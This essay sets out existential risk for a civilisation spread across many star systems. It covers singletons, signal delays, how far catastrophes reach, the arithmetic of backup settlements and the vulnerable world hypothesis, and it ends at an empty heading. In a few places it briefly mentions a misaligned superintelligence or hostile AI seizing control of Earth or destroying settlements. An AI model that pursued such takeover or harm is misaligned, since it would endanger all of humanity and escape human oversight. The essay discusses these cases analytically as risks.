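# Local and wider existential risks, and when containing them requires a singleton

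## Existential risk, singletons and the distances between stars

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of what humanity or its descendants could achieve. Most writing on these risks assumes that everyone lives on one planet. A smaller body of work covers which disasters could still end a civilisation spread over many stars, and whether preventing them would require a single supreme authority, called a singleton.

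Suppose people have settled 1,001 star systems, each consisting of a star and everything that orbits it, including settlements and machines. In one system, a war or a failed experiment kills everyone and leaves nothing habitable. Life continues in the other thousand, and people in the nearest ones learn of the disaster some years later. The catastrophe was total for those who died, but that does not determine whether it was an existential one.

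Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity. Victims can recover from an endurable disaster, while a terminal one kills them or cripples them for good. Existential risks are both global and terminal, where "global" covers all of humankind and its successors, wherever they live. The loss of the star system is therefore a local terminal disaster, like Bostrom's example of a genocide that annihilates a people. He argues that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan might also be terminal for the cities under attack, but would not be existential, because humanity's potential would survive it.

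Whether an event is existential can depend on how far civilisation has spread when it happens. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far beyond human intellect, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device to solve a mathematical problem. This would cause extinction if everyone lived in the solar system, but it would be a local disaster, despite the loss of Earth, if people also lived around a thousand other stars and the machine stayed in the solar system.

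As a rough measure, if civilisation occupies N star systems of equal worth and permanently loses one, the direct loss is 1/N. That is everything when N is 1, half when N is 2, and about a tenth of one per cent when N is 1,001. The loss of potential could be smaller, since the survivors can resettle the ruined system or go elsewhere, or larger, if they relied on the lost system for something they cannot make themselves. Bostrom's wording does not specify the value of N at which a loss stops being "drastic", and probably no wording could.

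All of this assumes that the disaster stays where it started. Catastrophes vary enormously in their reach, the distance from their origin within which they can do decisive harm. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone (2025) sorts dangers roughly by reach. Volcanic eruptions, nuclear war and asteroid impacts threaten one planet. A superflare from the local sun threatens the settlements around it. A supernova can harm several neighbouring systems, and a quasar could sterilise large regions of the inner galaxy. Stone's widest category is what some authors call "galactic x-risks", events that could destroy the long-term potential of a spacefaring civilisation of any size. One candidate is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state, which would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy all matter it reached.

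A system-bounded risk is one that cannot reach beyond the star system where it starts. A spreading risk is one that, once started in one star system, could destroy civilisation in all or most of the others. The supernova fits neither description, because a risk's reach can be any distance.

### What a singleton is

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Later writers use this definition, which comes from *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a short note that a philosophy journal published in 2006. In an earlier mailing-list post, Bostrom (1998) said he was still looking for a really good definition, though he already held that a singleton could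 contain many independent minds.

Several familiar arrangements fall short of a singleton. A hegemon is the strongest state among many, but its rivals can arm, form alliances and overtake it. Under a balance of power, states check one another and no authority stands above them. A treaty holds while each party chooses to keep it or the others can force it to, and a signatory that can withdraw and survive remains supreme in its own territory. World government comes closest. Bostrom counts it as one type of singleton among many, but a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach.

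Bostrom's many possible singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody else could threaten or thwart. A singleton does not require a government. If all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, Bostrom would count the values and the people who hold them as an "agency" in his broad sense.

He also describes a self-enforcing moral code that requires its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people have adopted it and can check on one another easily enough, outsiders do better by joining, and eventually everybody joins. To count as a singleton, the code must also be prescriptive enough to coordinate what a whole society does, which a code of good manners would not be.

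A singleton also doesn't have to run anyone's daily life. It could contain many different people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and they could elect those who set its goals. Bostrom imagines a machine that guarantees security in the background, where its subjects hardly notice it, and doesn't interfere in anything else.

If a code that nobody gains by breaking counts as a singleton, then a treaty with good enough inspections and penalties might count too. The claim that only a singleton could contain a danger then comes close to the tautology that only an effective arrangement could contain it. The claim is still informative if it means that containing the danger requires an arrangement that no party could get away with leaving or arming against.

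Bostrom argues that all singletons can solve coordination problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. His examples include arms races and a scramble for space in which competitors use up the resources they are racing for. But singletons also have drawbacks. When one state among many goes bad, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can emigrate, and better-run neighbours offer its reformers a model. Under a bad singleton none of these remedies exists, so the whole civilisation goes bad, and with good enough surveillance and other security technology it might stay that way for ever. Bostrom nonetheless thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, mostly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond. He is extrapolating from a trend on a single planet, where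 messages and armies got faster at every step.

*Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on the blog Technically Exists, objects that no agency can prevent every threat to its existence. The heat death of the universe would destroy even a singleton, and so would vacuum decay that began naturally. Read literally, Bostrom's definition therefore describes nothing. The sensible fix is to read it as covering only threats that somebody could cause or avert. The post's own reasoning supports this reading, since it classes a threat as inevitable only if no agency could bring it about. A singleton would therefore still need to be able to prevent vacuum decay set off by a reckless laboratory.

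### One domain or many

A singleton is always defined relative to a domain. LessWrong's community encyclopedia entry *Singleton* describes effective control over "its domain". That domain could be a planet, a star system or, in principle, a galaxy. Bostrom allows that many singletons could coexist in the universe if they were far enough apart to be out of causal contact, so nothing one did could ever affect another.

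A local singleton is a singleton whose domain is one star system. Neighbouring stars are in causal contact, so on Bostrom's strict wording a local singleton counts as a singleton only if nothing from outside can overthrow or destroy it. That might be true if conditions are defence-dominant, meaning that holding something requires far fewer resources than taking or destroying it. It would not be true if a neighbour could start a spreading risk. An agency could therefore have perfect control over everything that orbits its star and still not be a singleton, because of what people do around another star.

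### Signal delays

Nothing travels faster than light, so news from a place takes at least as long to arrive as light does. The round trip, which is the minimum time between sending a question and receiving the answer, takes twice as long. Most of the figures below come from NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*, and the width of the galaxy comes from an article in The Next Web (2020).

| From Earth to | One-way delay | Question and answer |
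|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |
| Neptune | 4 hours 10 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Voyager 1 (November 2026) | 1 day | 2 days |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.24 years | about 8.5 years |
| A distance equal to the galaxy's width | about 100,000 years | about 200,000 years |
| The Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 5 million years |

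The jump comes between the fourth row and the fifth. Inside the Solar System, delay would be a nuisance to a central authority, as the space probe Voyager 1 shows. Four days before it reached one light-day from Earth in November 2026, engineers noticed that its signal no longer carried any data. IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* reported that each instruction takes a day to arrive and the reply takes another day, and that NASA expected finding the cause could take weeks or longer. Governing people, who may deceive, would be harder than diagnosing one old, uncrewed probe, but a government could still live with two-day exchanges. At Proxima Centauri the same exchange takes eight and a half years, and most stars are much farther away.

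The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* concludes that no single capital can govern across such delays in any ordinary sense, because orders arrive after the facts have changed. Each settlement would therefore need some authority of its own. The essay relies on history, but the historical evidence is more mixed than its conclusion. Rome and Britain held distant provinces when messages took weeks or months, and chartered companies such as the Dutch East India Company built near-sovereign power across oceans. They did so by posting governors and soldiers who could act without asking. Delay rules out command from a distance but not rule by an authority already on the spot, although no empire has had to keep such an authority loyal for thousands of years.

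Warning time shrinks as a threat's speed approaches that of light. Suppose a neighbour D light-years away launches something harmful at a speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light. News of the launch arrives after D years and the object after D/v years, so the warning time is D/v − D years. An object from Proxima Centauri travelling at half the speed of light would give 4.24 years of warning. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, it would give about sixteen days. At the speed of light there would be no warning, because the harm and the news would arrive together. These are best cases, which assume that somebody was watching and understood what they saw.

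Stopping a neighbour before anything happens is harder still. The first sign of dangerous work takes D years to arrive, and a force sent in response takes another D/v. From Earth to Proxima Centauri at half the speed of light, the total is nearly thirteen years. The Next Web's article describes a kilometres-long "worldship", on which generations would live and die, that might reach half a per cent of the speed of light. At that speed the response would take about 850 years. If the dangerous work takes less time than the response, outsiders cannot prevent it by force. They can radio an order to stop, which would arrive some eight and a half years after the work began, but they would depend on somebody there obeying it.

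Punishment after the fact keeps order in most human societies, but it also works poorly across interstellar distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) imagines an aggressor that conquers an inhabited galaxy. Its neighbours might need millions of years to find out and prepare a response, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than contribute to the expedition. Any punishment would fall on the culprits' remote descendants, so the threat of it would be a weak deterrent, and it would not deter anyone willing to destroy everyone, themselves included. Forethought concludes that enforcement has to be local and preventive, and proposes sending an enforcer with every probe.

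The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settled space might become a war zone because no one could police it. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) reconstructs the argument premise by premise. Torres starts from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that people without a common power over them fall into a war of all against all. Peace in space would need such a power, a "Leviathan", but distance makes one impossible to build. Deterrence would also be hard to maintain among colonies that evolve into different species and have weapons of enormous range. Torres concludes that colonising space brings a danger of catastrophic war that nobody can remove, and recommends delaying colonisation for as long as possible.

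John Danaher, who writes Philosophical Disquisitions, doubts this. Hobbes's trap requires rivals who compete for scarce resources and feel threatened by each other, and colonies that share nothing and seldom communicate have little to fight about. He sees little reason for anyone to care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Cirkovic (2018) also rejects the Hobbesian picture as largely flawed. He worries more that people will take it seriously and put off settling space.

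Danaher has the stronger argument about motives for war, at least for colonies that really are isolated and self-sufficient. But regardless of motive, people would have reason to care about neighbours 200 light-years away if those neighbours could start something, even by accident, that would reach that far.

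## The argument that local dangers need only local containment

If nothing those neighbours could do would ever reach 200 light-years, there is a simple case for leaving each star system to look after itself. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. The danger cannot do decisive harm beyond the star system where it starts.
2. People in other systems survive, can live without the lost system, and can resettle it or settle somewhere else.
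3. The systems' failures are largely independent, so one loss does not bring on the others and no common cause is likely to destroy them all.
4. Each system can police the danger within its own borders.
5. Civilisation can therefore survive the danger without any authority above the individual systems.

The conclusion is about whether civilisation survives, and it does not imply that the people of a lost system matter less, however many people live elsewhere. If a war kills ten billion people around one star, calling it "not existential" means only that civilisation survives in other systems. Those systems might still have good reasons to send help, or to support an authority that protects people from their own rulers.

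The argument also covers one danger at a time. It would have to hold for every danger to show that a civilisation could do without a higher authority altogether.

### How far dangers reach

Most of the catastrophes people worry about today would wreck only one planet. In *The end of the worlds* (2015), the futurist Anders Sandberg asked which ones could reach further. He wanted to know whether existential risk might explain why nobody has seen signs of aliens. It could do so only if some disaster reliably destroyed civilisations before they spread. Nuclear war and engineered germs are poor candidates, because a species could invent rockets long before it understood uranium or genetics, and once it lived on several planets it would be largely immune to both.

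For disasters that simply release energy, Sandberg gives a formula. Energy E that spreads out evenly covers, at distance r, a sphere with an area of 4πr², so each square metre receives E/4πr². If people can survive any dose below e, they are safe beyond

r = √(E / 4πe).

The lethal range of a burst grows with the square root of its energy, so doubling the range takes four times the energy. Proxima Centauri is about 9,000 times as far from the Sun as Neptune is. A burst from the Sun that was barely lethal at Neptune's distance would therefore need about 80 million times as much energy to be lethal at Proxima Centauri. Sandberg concludes that sterilising interstellar volumes takes energies comparable to a supernova's.

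Concentrating all the energy into a beam that covers a fraction f of the sky increases its range by a factor of √(1/f). Sandberg adds that a beam affects a smaller total volume, but this looks like a mistake, since the volume of a cone grows with the cube of its length. A beam that covers a ten-thousandth of the sky reaches 100 times as far as an even burst and sweeps through 100 times the volume. Reaching another system takes much less energy when somebody aims it, so this is mostly a worry about weapons.

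The table combines Sandberg's reasoning with the classification by Stone.

| Danger | How far it reaches | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | One planet | The harm comes through that planet's surface and air |
| Nuclear war | One planet, plus any outposts that missiles hit | Nuclear winter needs an atmosphere, and scattered targets are hard to hit |
| Pandemic | Wherever infected people or stored germs arrive | Long voyages |
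| Superflare | Everything around one star | Radiation thins out with distance |
| Failed stellar engineering | Usually everything around one star | Radiation and debris thin out with distance |
| Supernova | Several neighbouring systems | Radiation thins out, but from a far stronger source |

Asteroids are the easiest case. Cirkovic reports the traditional estimate that an impact has about a one in a hundred million chance of ending humanity each year, or one in a million per century. If two inhabited planets each faced that risk independently, the chance of losing both in the same century would be about one in a trillion. Nuclear weapons work in space, but Stone thinks it would be very difficult to hit every planet, moon and station, and a self-sustaining colony somewhere would very probably survive.

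Pandemics are harder to classify as local or wider risks, because germs copy themselves. Stone counts engineered pandemics as a kind of self-replicating machine, but doubts that they would spread well through space unless someone deliberately carried them. Even at half the speed of light, a ship would take eight and a half years to travel from Earth to Proxima Centauri, so a disease that kills within weeks would kill the crew long before they arrived. A germ that causes no symptoms for years might still make the trip, as might a frozen sample, and someone could send instructions for making the germ by radio, which would arrive sooner.

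Settling more planets around the same star gives little protection against a superflare, which could destroy ozone layers and change surface temperatures on several of them. People in space habitats might be worse off, because they have no atmosphere above them. This is a good reason to treat the star system, rather than the planet, as the unit of containment. Stone expects an advanced civilisation to cope by predicting flares and building shields, neither of which requires help from another star system.

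Stellar engineering could fail on the same scale. Stone's examples include a botched attempt to prolong the Sun's life and a scheme to turn Jupiter into a star by seeding it with a small black hole. Sandberg observes that such accidents could irradiate a fairly large volume, but they would not be designed to cause harm and would not follow people who flee. He also expects such projects to come late in a civilisation's history, with plenty of time to escape.

 

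A supernova is a counterexample to the first premise as worded, but the argument still holds if "beyond the star system" is changed to "beyond some region much smaller than the settled one". Stone makes the equivalent point about timing, that dangers of limited range are existential only during a fairly brief phase, before people have spread beyond their reach. A higher authority would also be of little use against a natural supernova, since a ban could not prevent one.

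Brute force can only cause destruction on scales much smaller than a galaxy. Cirkovic calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would require the energy equivalent of the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns, which is more than any known natural process releases. It would also take tens of millions of years.

The exceptions are processes that keep themselves going and threats that somebody designed. Vacuum decay would never stop spreading, whereas a black hole that swallows a planet does not go on to swallow the next one. Sandberg expects mindless threats to have a shorter range than intelligent ones, because an attacker who knows where the targets are and how they work can do more harm with the same energy. Stone adds that almost anything able to destroy one star system could threaten a galaxy if somebody used it millions of times.

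### Living on without the lost system

A settlement outside the range of a disaster may still die out if it depended on something the disaster destroyed. In the discussion under Matthew Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), one reader objects that people on another planet would probably need technology at least as good as today's to survive, and might rely on Earth for manufacturing. Another replies that a colony can be useful insurance without being fully independent, as long as it can outlast the catastrophe and then return to Earth.

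Christopher Lankhof's essay *Security Among the Stars* (2023) assesses how settling the Solar System would change each widely accepted existential risk. Lankhof finds that settlement would immediately reduce some risks, such as supervolcanic eruptions, but would not affect others, such as rogue AI. He gives great weight to knock-on effects, in which a local catastrophe causes settlements it did not directly hit to collapse. Preventing these effects costs money, and he sees a trade-off between a settlement's security and its economic viability.

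An order for a spare part would take more than four years to travel from Proxima Centauri to Earth, and the part would take even longer to come back. At such distances, a settlement that could not make its own essentials would die even without a catastrophe. The weak point is more likely to be a young settlement that can feed itself but cannot yet build starships. It would keep people alive, but it could not replace a lost neighbour until it had grown.

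### The arithmetic of backups

Suppose each of n settlements has a chance q of dying out in a given century, independently of the others. The chance that all of them die out in the same century is qⁿ. If q is 10 per cent, that chance is 1 per cent for two settlements, 0.1 per cent for three and one in a million for six.

Backup settlements protect civilisation much better than they protect the people living in it. In any given century, there is a 47 per cent chance that everyone in at least one of the six settlements would die.

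Six settlements would not last for ever, even if the survivors replaced every loss within the century. A one-in-a-million risk of losing all six each century leaves a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million centuries, and the chance keeps falling towards zero after that. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, found that the number of copies needs to grow only with the logarithm of time to stop the chance of survival from falling to zero. This means adding a fixed number of copies each time the civilisation's age multiplies by ten.

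Take q at 10 per cent again, start with six settlements, and add two at each tenfold increase in age:

| Centuries | Settlements | Chance of total loss per century | Chance over the whole period, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 6 | 1 in a million | 9 in a million |
| 10 to 99 | 8 | 1 in 100 million | 0.9 in a million |
| 100 to 999 | 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.09 in a million |

Each period is ten times as long as the one before, but the risk per century is 100 times smaller, so each row adds a tenth as much risk as the previous row. If the table continued for ever, the last column would sum to 10 in a million, so the civilisation has at least a 99.999 per cent chance of never dying out. It needs only 20 settlements after a billion years.

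Adding one settlement at each step would not be enough. The risk per century would fall tenfold at each step, but each period would be ten times as long as the last, so every period would add the same 9 in a million and the sum would eventually exceed any limit.

The general proof works the same way. Let N(t) be the number of settlements in century t. The chance of surviving for ever is the product of 1 − q^N(t) over all centuries, and it stays above zero if the sum of q^N(t) is finite. If N(t) is log_a(t) plus a starting number, q^N(t) shrinks in proportion to t^(−b), where b = ln(1/q) / ln(a). The sum is finite when b > 1, which requires a < 1/q. With q at 10 per cent, that means adding more than one settlement each time t grows tenfold.

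Sandberg and Armstrong assume that copying is much faster than dying, but slow starships weaken that assumption. A worldship's voyage to Proxima Centauri would take 850 years, nearly as long as the 1,000 years that a settlement with a 10 per cent risk per century lasts on average. Civilisation could still survive if each settlement founded, on average, more than one lasting successor before it died, but it would need a larger reserve of settlements to get through runs of bad luck. There would be enough room to expand, because the speed of light allows the number of copies to grow with the cube of time, much faster than the logarithmic growth that survival requires.

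Eubanks (2008) distinguishes two ways to survive indefinitely: being many and being smart. Natural selection relies on numbers, whereas a single individual or civilisation has to rely on intelligence. Settling other stars is an attempt to turn one civilisation into many, and numbers offer protection only to the extent that the attempt succeeds.

### Failures with a common cause

Now add a chance c per century that something destroys every settlement at once. The total risk becomes

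c + (1 − c)qⁿ,

which never falls below c, however many settlements there are. With c at 0.1 per cent and q at 10 per cent, the total is about 10 per cent for one settlement, 0.2 per cent for three and 0.1 per cent for six. Sixty settlements do no better than six to any degree that matters. If c never changes, the chance of lasting 10,000 centuries is at most one in 22,000.

Partial dependence reduces protection much less. In a toy example, Sandberg and Armstrong suppose that a fraction r of the settlements always survive or fail together, while the rest are independent. The linked group counts as a single settlement, so M settlements protect as well as 1 + (1 − r)M independent ones. If half are linked, ten settlements protect as well as six independent ones. Sandberg and Armstrong still expect common causes to dominate in reality, and they see no advantage in making more copies past a certain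 point.

The philosopher Toby Ord raises this objection in *The Precipice* (2020). He accepts that a growing number of independent settlements would have a good chance of lasting indefinitely, but points out that many risks are correlated. Disease, war, tyranny or the lock-in of bad values on one planet makes the same thing somewhat more likely on others. Ord considers vacuum decay and AI with goals hostile to ours almost completely correlated, and presumes that some undiscovered risks are correlated too. Space settlement would therefore help but could not make humanity safe by itself.

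A civilisation can offset the risks that Ord calls "somewhat more likely" to affect other planets after striking one by adding settlements, but the "almost completely correlated" risks set a minimum that more settlements can't reduce. Ord is writing about planets, and the distance between stars should weaken several of these correlations. Cirkovic thinks defenders of a planetary system would have an advantage of orders of magnitude in scouting, supply and concentrating their forces, and that anyone seeking resources could go to one of billions of undefended stars instead.

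Ideas could spread between stars more easily than armies. Cirkovic grants that harmful political or religious movements could spread by radio, even as self-copying software, but he expects resistance to improve as it has with computer viruses. This is somewhat reassuring, although defences against a new virus usually improve after the first infections. Settlements could also share a weakness without exchanging any messages. If they all started with the same life-support design, and it had a flaw that took 300 years to appear, they could all fail in the same way, and the remedy would be to use different designs.

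In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) uses correlated risk to challenge the idea that humanity is passing through a short dangerous period, after which existential risk will fall to a low level and stay there. Whether risk falls matters because the expected value of the future is much higher when risk is low. In his simplest model, where every century has the same value and the same risk r, that expected value is (1 − r)/r centuries, which is four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent.

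Space settlement is one proposed reason why existential risk might fall. Thorstad agrees that it would greatly reduce natural risks, but these are a tiny part of the total. He cites Ord's estimates of one in 10,000 for natural risks over the next century and one in six for all existential risks. On those figures, removing every natural risk would reduce the total by about 0.06 per cent. Much of the rest comes from engineered diseases and misaligned AI, and Thorstad thinks a machine that could take control of all life on Earth could probably also deal with a small colony on Mars.

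His examples are all inside the Solar System. He concedes that distant descendants living around many stars might have some protection, but says this is many millennia away. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, humanity's chance of lasting even 50 centuries is about one in 70,000. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects settling other stars to protect humanity soon, but it leaves open whether star systems, once settled, could contain local dangers separately.

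Rendall replies to both Thorstad and Ord that a dangerous message needs a recipient as well as a sender, and he thinks it unlikely that every settlement would keep listening. Some groups would leave for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, and others specifically to preserve humanity. Many would cut themselves off and work hard to prevent contact. Others might give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and live on for a long time. Only a minority would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

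The arithmetic supports Rendall if the choices are independent. If each of 1,001 systems has a 1 per cent chance of isolating itself successfully, the chance that none does is about one in 23,000. But isolation would have to last a very long time, and Rendall admits that even the totalitarian states of the twentieth century could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio. A reader objects that a hostile AI could send a killer probe, which would not need anyone to listen. Rendall thinks an AI would need strange motives to hunt down isolated settlements. He accepts that isolation may not help against vacuum decay. Another difficulty is that nobody could inspect a settlement that cannot be contacted.

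In a second reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall argues that multiplying the same risk century after century exaggerates some dangers. The arrival of superintelligent AI might be a one-time transition, and some suspected dangers may turn out to be impossible. A shared risk of 10 per cent that comes only once leaves a 90 per cent chance of survival, whereas the same risk in every century is eventually fatal. Rendall puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent, and his candidates include space settlement and a benign superintelligent singleton.

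In the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad says that avoiding eventual extinction requires risk to keep falling, in most models exponentially or faster. A slower fall can be enough in the backup scheme, where risk declines roughly as the inverse square of time. Risk from common causes must also fall fast enough. A civilisation can face some shared risk this century and still have a chance of avoiding eventual extinction, provided that the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite amount and no single century is certain to be fatal.

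### Policing at home

The argument assumes that each system can police itself, but it doesn't require every system to do so well. If dangers stay within the system where they arise and failures are independent, civilisation can survive a lot of bad policing. The six settlements above had a very poor safety record, but they were still very unlikely to die out together.

Incentives also support local containment, because when all the harm stays inside a system, its inhabitants cannot save money on safety at their neighbours' expense. They may still be badly governed, because the faction that takes a risk can be different from the people who die from it. Controlling some dangers might require a strict authority within the system, perhaps a local singleton. Under this argument, each star system would have to solve that problem itself, but messages within it would take hours rather than years.

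An authority over all the systems might police them better, but it could also endanger all of them at once. Sandberg and Armstrong discuss a small version of this problem. The mechanism that detects and replaces dead copies can itself go wrong, so they recommend having several independent mechanisms, whose number should also grow slowly over time. With 20 independent settlements and q at 10 per cent, the chance of losing them all in one century is one in a hundred billion billion. Better policing could lower the risk by no more than that, so even a very small chance that the central authority would ruin every system would outweigh the gain.

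Additional settlements would add to the risk if a single settlement could endanger all the others. Another reader in the discussion of Thorstad's paper notes that extinction normally requires everyone to die, but in particularly bad cases it requires only that someone, somewhere, wants to destroy everything. Stone's *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026) therefore looks for a number of independent colonies large enough to survive local catastrophes but small enough for somebody to coordinate or monitor.

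## Why containment is a worldwide task while everyone lives around one star

There are no independent colonies yet. Everyone lives around the Sun, almost all of them on Earth, so a catastrophe confined to the Solar System could still reach everyone. The argument for local containment relies on survivors around other stars, so it does not apply until people live there.

Policing also has to meet a much higher standard. A civilisation with a single settlement would have to make that settlement 100,000 times safer to be as secure as a civilisation with six independent settlements that each face a 10 per cent risk per century. If containing a danger required a local singleton, that singleton would rule everyone alive, and there would be no neighbours to overthrow it.

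### Settlements on Mars or in orbit

A town on Mars that could make its own air, food and spare parts could survive an asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption or a nuclear winter on Earth, and the voyage of several months would keep out most fast-acting diseases. Settlements in Earth orbit could get similar protection if they needed no supplies from Earth, although missiles could reach them much more easily.

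Other dangers, such as a superflare, could reach every settlement around the Sun. Hostile software could travel to Mars by radio within 22 minutes. Cremer and Kemp (2021) warn in *Democratising Risk* that the attempt to settle space could itself end in catastrophe if it sets off an arms race and large-scale war.

A Mars settlement would be close enough to threaten Earth but hard to police. A government on Earth could talk to the settlers every day, but officers sent to shut down a dangerous laboratory would take months to arrive. For dangers that can cross between planets, the settlement would therefore be one more territory to police and would do little good as a backup.

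### The vulnerable world hypothesis

How strict the policing must be depends on what people can invent. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than caution, and points out that people cannot un-invent a technology.

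The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
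- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (1.2 billion of the eight billion people alive), or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom sets the bar this low because he wants to know when the outcome without drastic measures would be bad enough to justify them, and that point comes well before extinction. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no invention ever threatened humanity's survival. He calls the version about existential catastrophe x-VWH. He thinks it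 is an open question whether the main hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes reactors and bombs possible. Atomic bombs turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

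In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If he convinces the American government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, the physicists who lose their jobs will wonder why, and some will work it out. Scientists abroad will discover it independently. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries instead, but some people would hide theirs, and broken glass is everywhere. In the optimistic version, people lose many cities, abandon others, and live without glass or electricity under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build another bomb. The knowledge survives, and the danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make glass and generate electricity.

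Very few people would have to want this. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. At exactly one in a million, the world would have 8,000 such people. A Mars settlement of a million would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. If the settlers all shared the air in a few sealed buildings, one such person could be enough to destroy the settlement.

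The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it has to be to count as this kind of vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people could build a bomb of a few kilotons in a year, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could make a germ that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

### Other ways to be vulnerable

Civilisation can also be vulnerable because people with ordinary motives have reasons to cause destruction. During the Cold War, missile submarines gave each superpower a way to retaliate after a surprise attack. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whoever attacks first expects to survive almost unharmed, so even a state that wants peace might attack for fear of being attacked first.

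In his "worse global warming" scenario, a great many people each do slight harm for an ordinary gain. If the climate were several times more sensitive than it is, their combined emissions might warm the world by 15 or 20 degrees instead of three. No person or state could cause the disaster alone.

In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment starts a reaction that converts ordinary matter into a different form and destroys the planet. The experimenters intend no harm, and would go ahead even in a perfectly coordinated world because they believe the benefits outweigh the risk. Published analyses put the chance of this accident close to zero, but such analyses can contain mistakes. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo thermonuclear test to yield six megatons, and at most eight. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would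 not contribute.

### Four ways to stabilise the world

Bostrom considers four ways to prevent a vulnerability from becoming a catastrophe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing them before they act, and governing relations between states.

Stopping all invention would be unrealistic, and so harmful that he would count it as an existential catastrophe itself. But he favours holding back particular technologies, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, while speeding up protective ones, such as monitoring for disease outbreaks. This can delay the danger, but not for long if attack remains easier than defence.

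Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from easy mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilisation, and that the number could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the total helps only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one. On a logarithmic scale, that gap covers about 30 per cent of one power of ten. If every power of ten is equally likely, the chance that the number falls in the gap is about 10 per cent for a range of three powers of ten, or 5 per cent for a range of six.

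Motives matter more when only a few states have the dangerous capability. A safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. When the whole population is tempted, better motives are again unlikely to prevent disaster. Bostrom imagines a harmful act that saves each person a fraction of their income, and guesses that half the world would do it for less than 1 per cent. Raising that threshold to 2 per cent would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between the two.

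That leaves policing and governance. For policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, around their neck. Software monitors the recordings and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. At $140 a person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name deliberately, as a reminder of the other ways such a system could be used. For governance, he imagines an institution that could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and could carry out inspections as intrusive as necessary.

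The table shows the remedy each danger requires. The last row is an inference from his remark that one cautious inventor helps only if less cautious ones do not rush in afterwards.

| Danger | Policing inside each state | Governance between states |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes (Type-1) | Essential, and almost perfect | Essential if any state declines to police |
| Safe first strike (Type-2a) | Little help, and might make matters worse | Essential |
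| Worse global warming (Type-2b) | Ordinary law enforcement is usually enough | Essential if some states leave the costs to others |
| Surprising strangelets (Type-0) | No help until somebody recognises the danger | Afterwards, could hold back less cautious states |

### When a state declines

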